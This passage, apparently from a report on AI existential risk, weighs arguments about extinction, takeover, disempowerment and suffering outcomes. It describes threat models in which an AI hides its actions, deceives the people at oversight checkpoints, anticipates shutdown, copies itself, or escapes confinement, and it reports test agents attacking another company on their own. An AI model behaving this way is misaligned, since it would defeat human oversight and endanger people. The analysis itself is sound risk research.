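The last row can lead to startling conclusions. Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population, about 500 trillion people would still be born. Bostrom estimates that digital minds spread across the reachable universe could live at least 10⁵⁸ lives, or 2 × 10⁴³ times as many. A successionist who adds up lives would therefore regard a safe, permanently human Earth as an almost total loss, far worse than a massacre of eight billion people followed by a flourishing machine civilisation. They would also consider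 a permanent ban on superintelligence, which some people want as protection against the worst case, nearly as bad as the worst case.

Sutton and Moravec do not go this far, and a successionist who does not treat lives as interchangeable does not have to either. But any successionist who cares about experience has to fear the second row, in which people die for the sake of successors that feel nothing. The only worse outcome would be successors that suffer. Nobody can yet tell which kind of machine the AI companies are building, so successionists have a reason of their own to want those companies to slow down.

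## The view that extinction is out of AI's reach

People who fear machine successors and people who welcome them mostly agree that AI could replace humanity. Sceptics doubt it, though few of them call extinction strictly impossible. Some think humans are too numerous and too scattered for anything to kill them all. Others expect people to notice the danger and stop it, or expect AI to change the world too slowly to overwhelm anyone.

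### Eight billion people in a great many places

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has come through ice ages, huge volcanic eruptions and plagues. If natural disasters had had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, its chance of lasting this long would have been

(1 − 10⁻⁴)^300,000 ≈ 10⁻¹³

If the natural risk of human extinction were 1 in 100,000 a year, our species would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving its roughly 300,000 years, so the risk is probably lower. Only a species that had survived could do this calculation, which weakens it as evidence, but mammal species typically last around a million years, which also suggests a lower risk.

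People could also suffer an enormous catastrophe without coming close to extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that one definition of a global catastrophe starts at ten million deaths, and another at a tenth of the world's population. Ten million people is about one in every 820 alive today.

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, examined this gap in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether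 it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

They considered three routes.

- Nuclear war: they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, some people would most likely survive.
- Engineered disease: they could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. Communities that cut themselves off would be the main obstacle.
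- Deliberate heating of the climate: ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but a deliberate effort on a much larger scale might leave none.

The team expected extinction to be so hard partly because the human population is very large. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill 99.99998 per cent of people to leave fewer than 2,000.

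RAND also listed four things an AI would need, whichever route it took:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI would fail without all four. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and he considers the catastrophe highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research, steps that would be useful whatever AI turned out to do.

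The study gives good reasons to think extinction would be difficult, but it does not show that AI could never cause it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling the heating scenario "a true extinction threat" that could disprove the team's hypothesis, though the team was unsure what AI would contribute to it. Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

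### Takeover first, extinction later

RAND found that extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios unless somebody intended it. This finding does not cover what Yudkowsky and Soares mainly expect, which is that people would die as a by-product of machine industry. A remote island can help protect people from a disease, but not from an industry that overheats the whole planet or covers it with solar panels. An AI could cause extinction this way without having that as its objective. If it already controlled the world and could maintain its own machines, it would also meet the other three requirements on RAND's list. The list therefore helps to identify when an AI would become dangerous in this way, but gives little reason to think that none ever will.

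*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objects that RAND looked at events in the wrong order, because an AI could first take control of humanity and then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors rarely kill everyone before taking control. In May 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that the attacker needed to kill only about 0.01 per cent of the population to take control.

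The figure leaves out four days of fighting before the bombing, and the German army was already in the country. But the occupation that followed supports the Observatory's wider point. With control of the population registers and the railways, the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Hiding and moving away are much less effective against a government than against an earthquake, although thousands of people survived in hiding.

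One reader found the reply unconvincing without a concrete example of how an AI would cause extinction, since even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools. The complaint is partly reasonable, because although a superintelligence might well find methods that RAND's team did not think of, nobody can assess them without a description. But the Observatory's more important claim, which does not depend on unknown methods, is that an AI in control would have billions of years to do what RAND considered too hard to do in one attempt.

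### An opponent that keeps trying

The long record of human survival is evidence about disasters that do not look for survivors. A volcano does not erupt again because some people got away. Suppose an AI made repeated attempts to kill everyone, each with a probability *p* of success. The chance that anyone would be left after *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 per cent (an invented figure), humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving one attempt, 37 per cent of surviving a hundred and less than 1 per cent of surviving five hundred. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish avoiding extinction for a specified period from avoiding it forever.

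The attempts would not really be independent. Survivors might learn to hide better, which would lower *p*. But they would also be fewer, poorer and less able to replace what they had lost, and according to RAND's own report, they would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". If each disaster killed 90% of the people left, ten disasters would reduce eight billion people to less than one.

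Campaigns against diseases give some idea of how much persistence matters. Smallpox had survived centuries of chance events when the World Health Organization intensified its eradication campaign in 1967. Health workers traced outbreaks to remote villages, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. Sceptics could reply that polio still circulates although a global campaign against it began in 1988, so a determined opponent can fail to reach the last few cases even when it is far more intelligent than its target.

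The Neanderthals are a closer precedent. They lived through several hundred thousand years of changing climate in Europe and western Asia, then disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Researchers still dispute the cause, and there is no sign that anyone planned it. But the Neanderthals' survival through ice ages was a poor guide to their prospects once modern humans arrived.

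If an AI could keep trying to cause human extinction, people's numbers and dispersal would mainly give them time. They would have to use that time to disable the AI, so the resilience argument depends on whether they could do so.

### Chances to intervene

The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Enlightenment Now* that anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with, and that the way to deal with it is "straightforward: don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI driving them extinct and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

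Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning as an argument about checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to make several mistakes:

- build the superintelligence
- give up control of the resources it runs on
- automate the whole economy
- let it have access to weapons of mass destruction
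- fail to shut it down when it became threatening.

If the checkpoints were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the disaster (another invented figure), the chance of all five failing would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. But a single cause could make them all fail. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the AI could deceive the people at every checkpoint, the total risk would be at least 10 per cent, however well the checkpoints worked otherwise.

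Swoboda and colleagues think people can stop a superintelligence only by deciding not to build it. Once it exists, they argue, it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into computer systems and keep copies of itself in many places. Anyone who tried to switch it off might find that it had foreseen the attempt, or that switching it off would also bring down the power grid.

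This argument relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. The same checkpoints might well stop a system only slightly more capable than people. An AI would also get human helpers through money and persuasion, but it would still need them until industry was fully automated. Building that much machinery in secret would be hard, but secrecy would be unnecessary if companies were already building it for profit.

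The decision whether to build a superintelligence comes early enough, but people would have to recognise what they were about to build, and every developer able to build it would have to choose not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen. AI models have gained new abilities unexpectedly, and methods for looking inside a model can give plausible but misleading explanations. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

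Both sides can cite evidence from 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. In one case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face on 11–13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. People noticed and stepped in, as Schmidt predicted, but only after the attack was over. A week's delay could matter far more with a superintelligence than with agents that can do only limited damage.

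Companies have also shown since 2023 that they will sometimes pause. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the weekly AI newsletter *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But they lasted only a few weeks and involved one company, while Pinker's advice requires every capable developer to refrain for as long as building a superintelligence would be dangerous.

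People could improve their chances by preparing. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends that developers build stronger safety cultures and design their systems to be secure from the start.

### AI as a normal technology

People would have many more chances to intervene if AI transformed the world slowly. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over much of today's work without ending civilisation. Even adherents who expect nearly full automation think people will keep a place in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

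The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) divides AI's effect on the world into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, some people start using the products, and then organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it has barely begun even in software engineering.

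Narayanan's main example is the electric factory. Factories once had a large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, which let them lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects AI to need reorganisation on the same scale.

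In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says existential threats are "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people research them. But he sees so many bottlenecks between a more capable AI and its effects, good or bad, that he expects the effects to take decades.

Some of these bottlenecks would slow a hostile AI much less than they would slow ordinary economic change. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it can use AI well, but a system could break into the hospital's computers without waiting for that training. AI might also shorten the reorganisation by helping to design the new factory, which electricity could not do. It would still have to wait for builders and machinery, so the history Narayanan describes remains a good reason to doubt that machines could run the whole economy within a year or two.

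Slow change would not rule out displacement either. If AI took 40 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 to transform industry, it would finish in the early 2060s, and Critch's gradual route to extinction would be complete by then. The extra time would help only if people wanted to change course.

Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He says he takes this possibility seriously but is not losing sleep over it. He thinks no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the weekly newsletters, gives the discontinuity much more weight. In *The Three AI Pills*, he argues that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. He expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything within the lifetimes of people alive today. In November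 2026 he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and also that they might not.

Evidence about self-improvement is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor reported this in August under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, however, Anthropic said Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. Neither result shows that the discontinuity has happened, but the share Anthropic reports is growing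 quickly enough that a forecast with this condition offers limited reassurance.

### LeCun and the limits of language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the current kind of AI will never become superintelligent. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Hinton's assessment is so different that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, as Swoboda and colleagues observe.

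LeCun argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world works, so it cannot plan in it as a child or a cat does. By his reckoning, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He has also given a mathematical reason for doubt. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

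(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of only 0.1 per cent, an answer 10,000 tokens long would be right less than once in 20,000 tries.

Models now do far better on long tasks than this formula suggests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* put this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most its tests could reliably measure. LeCun's formula is correct for errors that nobody can undo, but newer models often notice a mistake and go back, as o1 did in the break-in test that Yudkowsky described.

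Other sceptical forecasts have also aged badly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued in 2025 that language models were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and he says Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is a commentator's account of a very recent result, and mathematicians will want to check that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If the proof holds up, it will be very hard to maintain that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out.

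It would not refute LeCun's claim about the physical world. A computer can check each line of a proof almost instantly, but a robot has to try repairing a pump to learn whether it can, and an AI would have to do a great many such repairs to manage without people. Even if LeCun is right about this, he could still be wrong that present methods are safe, because an AI that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion could get people to do the physical work for a while.

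LeCun also thinks that machines will eventually reach human level. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a different design, in which a system learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. Part of the system would score how good or bad each predicted outcome was, and the most basic of these scores would be fixed so that learning could not change them. He expects engineers to control these machines with such fixed objectives. If he is right about language models but succeeds with his own design, people would still face a superintelligence, and their safety would depend on whether he had fixed the right objectives.

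## Whether the future divides into a best case and a worst case

Many people who disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be still expect either something wonderful or the end of humanity, with little in between. This claim needs its own defence, because even if AI could kill everyone, paradise might not be the likely result if it didn't.

### The best or the worst thing

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of this view on 19 October 2016, when he opened a research centre on the future of intelligence. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said the rise of powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". But in the same speech he warned of autonomous weapons, new ways for a few people to oppress the many, and great disruption to the economy. Most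 of these would be bad, but not the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so his list of dangers doesn't fit his conclusion very well.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar remark at a venture-capital event in San Francisco on 12 January 2023. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) reports him saying that the good case was so good that anyone who described it would sound crazy, and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". Shin (2023) adds that he was talking to StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital. Altman's claim was weaker than Hawking's because he named the two ends of a range and left open how likely the middle was. He also spoke of accidental misuse of AI, which could do enormous harm and still leave most people alive.

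Tim Urban set out the idea at greater length in an essay for his blog Wait But Why (2015). He pictured each species walking along a balance beam. About 99.9 per cent of all species have fallen off one side, into extinction, and none has come back. On the other side he put immortality, which no species has reached. A species that landed there would never go extinct, and its members might never have to die. He credited Bostrom with the idea that these are two "attractor states". Urban expected superintelligence to knock humanity off the beam, so he thought people should ask only when this would happen and on which side they would land.

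Later in the essay, Urban allowed that the result might be "something in between". He also cited a survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts about the long-run effects of human-level AI. On average, the experts gave a 52 per cent chance to good or extremely good effects, 31 per cent to bad or extremely bad ones, and 17 per cent to a roughly neutral result. "Extremely good" effects made up 24 points of the 52, and "extremely bad" effects 18 of the 31, which left 58 per cent for outcomes between the two extremes. Urban guessed that the neutral share would have been smaller if the question had been about superintelligence.

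People described the future as heaven or hell well before the current AI boom. In his book *Radical Evolution*, the journalist Joel Garreau gave those names to two scenarios and added a third, Prevail, in which people muddle through. Bostrom reviewed the book for Scientific American in *The future of humankind* (2005), under the heading "Scenarios from heaven to hell, with stops along the way".

Public discussion now includes few positions between the best case and the worst case. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared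 with 37 per cent for conclusions about jobs. These figures describe the attitudes of guests on one podcast, and they don't show that the guests believed in only two outcomes. A pessimist might, for example, expect people to survive without any power.

### Why the present might not last

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) started by sorting possible futures into four families, but he also gave an argument that could support dividing them into a best case and a worst case.

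- Extinction: humanity dies out.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls and recovers again and again.
- Plateau: technology levels off near, or somewhat above, its present level.
- Posthumanity: technology changes the human condition radically, for example by making lives extremely long.

Bostrom argued that the two middle families become less likely the further ahead one looks. Collapse could recur forever only if something brought down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone. Technology would stay on a plateau only if something stopped its development everywhere, and he saw no law of physics that would do this. Technical difficulty would probably only delay development, as long as people could solve the problem one step at a time. A decision to stop would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. So if each period brings some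 chance of leaving the present condition, humanity will probably leave it eventually.

Extinction is an absorbing state, a condition that nothing can leave after entering it. To get Urban's balance beam, one has to add that lasting success is another. Let *e* be the chance in each century that humanity dies out, and *t* the chance that it reaches lasting success. If both stay constant, the chance that humanity has reached neither after *n* centuries is

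(1 − *e* − *t*)ⁿ

and the share of futures that end in extinction approaches

*e* / (*e* + *t*)

If *e* is 1 per cent per century and *t* is 2 per cent (invented figures), the chance that humanity has neither died out nor succeeded after a hundred centuries is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8 per cent. The chance that it has died out by then is 31.7 per cent, and the chance that it has succeeded is 63.5 per cent. Over longer periods, these two chances approach one third and two thirds.

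The final shares depend only on the ratio of *e* to *t*. If slowing AI down halved both chances, humanity would take about twice as long to reach one state or the other, but a third of futures would still end in extinction. A delay improves the final shares only if people use it to make success more likely relative to extinction.

The argument also assumes, as Bostrom states explicitly, that the chance of leaving the present condition doesn't shrink too quickly. If the combined chance were 3 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, humanity would have a 94 per cent chance of never leaving. If the chance instead fell to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value in successive centuries, humanity would be certain to leave eventually, but there would be a 50 per cent chance that it still hadn't left after about six billion centuries, many times the age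 of the universe. Even a mathematical guarantee that humanity will leave can therefore have little practical importance.

Bostrom's example of something that could shrink the chance is a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance and population control. Such a system might prevent both extinction and superintelligence for a very long time, an outcome that few people would call the best case but that would not be the worst.

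Success might not last either. Bostrom notes that a posthuman civilisation could fall back to a human condition, whereas an extinct species stays extinct. Suppose that *e* and *t* are the same as before, but that a successful humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of returning to where it started. On average, it would reach success twice before it died out, for about a thousand centuries each time. The average time to extinction would be around 210,000 years, and every future would end in extinction. Bostrom answers that a civilisation spread over many planets might become steadily less likely to fall back. If the chance fell fast enough, success could be nearly as permanent as extinction.

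Posthumanity also does not have to be good. Bostrom avoids the word "progress" because greater technological ability might not make life better. Under his definition, a condition is posthuman if it has any one of several features, such as an enormous population or a very long life expectancy. A population of a trillion could meet the definition even if everyone in it were miserable. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect that the human condition will end, but it doesn't show that what follows will be the best case, even if people survive.

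### A third absorbing state

Permanent disempowerment is also an absorbing state, one that people cannot leave once they enter it. They could enter it suddenly, through a takeover, or slowly, through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that avoiding one extreme outcome does not mean avoiding the others. Including permanent disempowerment changes the calculation a good deal.

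Let *d* be the chance per century that humanity becomes permanently disempowered but survives. The final share of futures in which humanity succeeds is now

*t* / (*e* + *t* + *d*)

and the other two shares have the same denominator. The table uses invented chances again.

| Chances per century | Extinction | Disempowered survival | Lasting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1%, *d* = 0, *t* = 2% | 33% | 0 | 67% |
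| *e* = 1%, *d* = 1%, *t* = 2% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| *e* = 0.5%, *d* = 1.5%, *t* = 2% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

With only two absorbing states, anything that makes extinction less likely makes success more likely by the same amount. But in the last two rows, extinction becomes half as likely while success becomes no more likely, because the futures that no longer end in extinction all end in disempowerment instead.

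A real policy could have this effect if, for example, developers found a way to give AI a slight concern for people without learning to control it. More people might then survive a takeover, perhaps in the shelters that Greenblatt describes, but a takeover would be just as likely. Someone who tracked only the risk of extinction would report a great success. Many people would still want the policy because it could save billions of lives, but it would not make humanity more likely to keep control of its future.

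### Outcomes between the ends

Disempowered survival is a broad category. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve ways AI development could turn out, and people survive in nine of them.

| Who holds power | Tegmark's scenarios |
|---|---|
| People, without superintelligence | Egalitarian utopia (shared wealth and a guaranteed income); 1984 (a surveillance state bans the research); reversion (a return to simpler technology) |
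| People, using a confined superintelligence | Enslaved god |
| People and machines, under shared property laws | Libertarian utopia |
| A superintelligence that rarely interferes | Gatekeeper (prevents rival superintelligences); protector god (helps people in secret) |
| A superintelligence that rules openly | Benevolent dictator; zookeeper |
| No people remain | Conquerors; descendants; self-destruction |

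Counting scenarios doesn't give their probabilities, since Tegmark could have split any one of them into several. Some might also be temporary stages on the way to the best or worst case. In the libertarian utopia, the machines might eventually take people's property, and in the enslaved god scenario, the AI might escape. This defense of the two-sided picture is weaker for the scenarios in which a superintelligence rules, because it might be able to keep its arrangements in place for as long as it liked.

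In Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship scenario, the AI has ended disease and poverty. It divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, so people can live among others who share their religion, study what the AI has discovered, or spend their days on pleasure. They may not make weapons, avoid surveillance or build a second superintelligence. Many enjoy living this way, but others resent having no say in humanity's future, or find their lives hollow because nothing they do is difficult or important.

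In the zookeeper scenario, the AI keeps some people alive much as a zoo keeps animals. People survive alongside superintelligence in both this scenario and the dictatorship, so if coexistence meant only survival, the usual choice between extinction and coexistence would put a comfortable world and captivity in the same category. In this report, coexistence also requires that people have lives worth living, which excludes a sufficiently miserable zoo. People may still disagree about whether the dictatorship counts, since they differ on how much control they need in order to live well.

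It also matters whether people can change the arrangement. In Bess's world of United Nations delegates and machine advisers, people who found life hollow could still vote for something else. Tegmark's dictator could provide a higher standard of living, but its subjects would have to live with any mistake it made about what they need. A fairly good outcome that people can improve might therefore be worth more in the long run than a better one they cannot change.

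Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more general argument about the middle in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought. They divide the expected value of the future into two parts, the chance that humanity survives and how good the future would be if it did. In one illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and its future would then be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. On a scale where the best achievable future is worth 1, the expected value is

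0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the low figure for quality is plausible because a very good future is a narrow target. A rich and free society might lose most of what it could have achieved through a single moral error, such as mistreating vast numbers of conscious machines. The value of the future might depend on several things all going well. If it were the product of six factors, for example, and people got each half right, they would achieve less than 2 per cent of what was possible.

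The conclusion depends on what someone thinks a good future requires. If it requires using the resources of billions of galaxies in nearly the best way, almost every future falls far short. Many people would be satisfied with far less. If someone thinks that safe, happy and free lives on Earth would already be 90 per cent as good as the best possible future, then by the same formula, removing the 20 per cent risk to survival would add 0.18, and perfecting the surviving futures would add only 0.08. For this person, dividing the future into a best case and a worst case is a fairly good approximation, provided that survivors really would be safe, happy and free.

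### Outcomes worse than extinction

A future with an enormous amount of lasting misery could be worse than extinction, because an extinct species does not suffer. Researchers who study such futures call them s-risks, short for suffering risks. The two-sided picture also leaves these futures out, because it treats extinction as the worst outcome.

Several things could lead to an outcome like this. A human dictator might use superintelligence to make a cruel government permanent. An AI might run detailed simulations of minds for its own research, and these minds might be conscious and in pain, a possibility Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*. AIs in conflict might threaten to hurt beings their opponents cared about, and sometimes carry out the threat. Developers might also nearly succeed in aligning an AI, so that it kept people alive for the sake of some distorted version of their interests.

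The main reason to think such outcomes unlikely is that few goals require suffering. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would have no use for unhappy people, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to have no use for people at all. But suffering can occur without anyone wanting it. Farmers now raise and slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many in painful conditions, because this is a cheap way to produce meat. The example shows that an efficient industry can cause suffering on a huge scale, but not that a machine industry would, since machines would not need meat.

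Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a future filled with suffering. Someone might reasonably ignore the risk if it is very small, but it would still matter a great deal to anyone who judges futures by adding up the good and bad lives in them, because the suffering could be as large as the happiness in the best future. If the reachable universe could support the 10⁵⁸ good digital lives that Bostrom estimates, it could presumably also support 10⁵⁸ terrible ones.

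People also disagree about which outcomes would be worse than death. Prisoners in dreadful conditions usually want to go on living, which suggests that losing one's freedom is not always worse than dying. But the objection requires only that some possible futures be worse than death, and it is hard to deny that unrelieved agony for billions of beings would be.

### A choice between two designs

This can affect, for example, a government's choice between two designs for a superintelligence. The following probabilities are invented.

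| | Best outcome | Extinction | Worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Option B | 85% | 5% | 10% |

If the government sorts outcomes into a best case and a worst case, it will choose B, which has the higher chance of the best case. It will also choose B if it looks only at extinction risk, which is four times as high under A.

Now let the best outcome be worth 1, extinction 0, and the third outcome *v*. Option A is worth 0.80, and option B is worth

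0.85 + 0.10*v*

| Value of the third outcome (*v*) | Option A | Option B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than extinction) | 0.80 | 0.85 | B |
| −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Equal |
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| −10 | 0.80 | −0.15 | A |

If the third outcome is valued at −1, it is as bad as the best outcome is good, and the government should choose A, even though A is much more likely to kill everyone. The choice changes at −0.5. A government that never valued the third outcome separately would not notice that it had a decision to make.

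The two options are somewhat realistic. If the AI in option A failed, it would be indifferent to people, much like the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and everyone would die. The method behind option B might instill human values more often, but its partial failures would produce an AI that cared about people in the wrong way. Such an AI might have a reason to keep people alive in misery, which an indifferent AI would not. Some s-risk researchers therefore worry that improving alignment could make some of the worst outcomes more likely before it made them less likely.

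This does not make alignment research a bad idea. If, for example, a partial failure left people in a comfortable but powerless position worth 0.3, option B would be worth 0.88, clearly the better choice. The worry depends on how alignment would fail, and nobody has enough evidence to put firm numbers on that.

### Two categories as a rule for policy

Defenders of the two-sided picture can accept all this and still consider it a useful simplification. Governments rarely know the probabilities of the options they choose between, and they need agreement from people with very different ideas of a good future. Those people can agree that everyone's death would be a disaster without settling whether a benevolent dictatorship would be bearable. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of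 extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Far fewer would have signed a statement that ranked all twelve of Tegmark's scenarios.

Many measures also reduce several dangers at once. An AI that people can reliably switch off is less likely to kill, imprison or torment them.

Bostrom provides a better version of the two-sided picture. He defines an existential disaster as one that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential for desirable development. Under this definition, a permanent zoo counts as a disaster along with extinction. He has also proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Every outcome either includes an existential disaster or doesn't, so a third absorbing state is no longer a problem for the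 two-sided picture.

The rule can still give the wrong answer because it treats all disasters alike. Someone following it in the example would choose option B, which has an 85 per cent chance of an acceptable outcome, no matter how terrible the third outcome was.

There is a fairly precise condition under which two categories are enough. If the good outcomes are worth *g* on average, the bad ones are worth *b*, and both averages are the same for every option, then an option with a probability *p* of a good outcome is worth

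*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Since *g* is greater than *b*, the option with the highest *p* is always best. In the example, suppose a third of the bad outcomes under both options were worse than extinction, with a value of −1. Option A would be worth about 0.73 and option B 0.80, so B would be the better option, as the simple rule implies. The rule gave the wrong answer earlier because B changed the kind of failure as well as its probability.

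Dividing the future into a best case and a worst case is fairly safe when judging measures such as better testing, which make most kinds of failure less likely at once. It is unsafe when a measure reduces one danger by increasing another. A worldwide surveillance state might stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, but it could also become a permanent dictatorship. Giving AI legal rights might avoid a war but leave people with less influence. To judge proposals like these, people have to compare the bad outcomes with one another, which they can avoid doing if they group them all into one worst case.

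### The view from people alive now

The best and worst cases also look different depending on whose future is at stake. At the end of his essay, Urban wanted AI development to be as slow and careful as possible when he thought about humanity, but extreme caution appealed to him less once he considered that he might not have to die.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this second thought into a series of models. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette. A healthy person who plays Russian roulette risks death for nothing, whereas everyone alive today will die anyway, mostly within a century, unless somebody finds a way to prevent ageing and disease. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could find one. He takes a person-affecting stance, counting only what happens to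 people who already exist.

The basic calculation is short. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping them as healthy as young adults. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is *p*, building it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below about 97 per cent, which is also the limit in Bostrom's simplest model. He doesn't conclude that such a risk would be acceptable. The model gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the coming year, and most people would not. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, for example, the limit would fall to 83 per cent.

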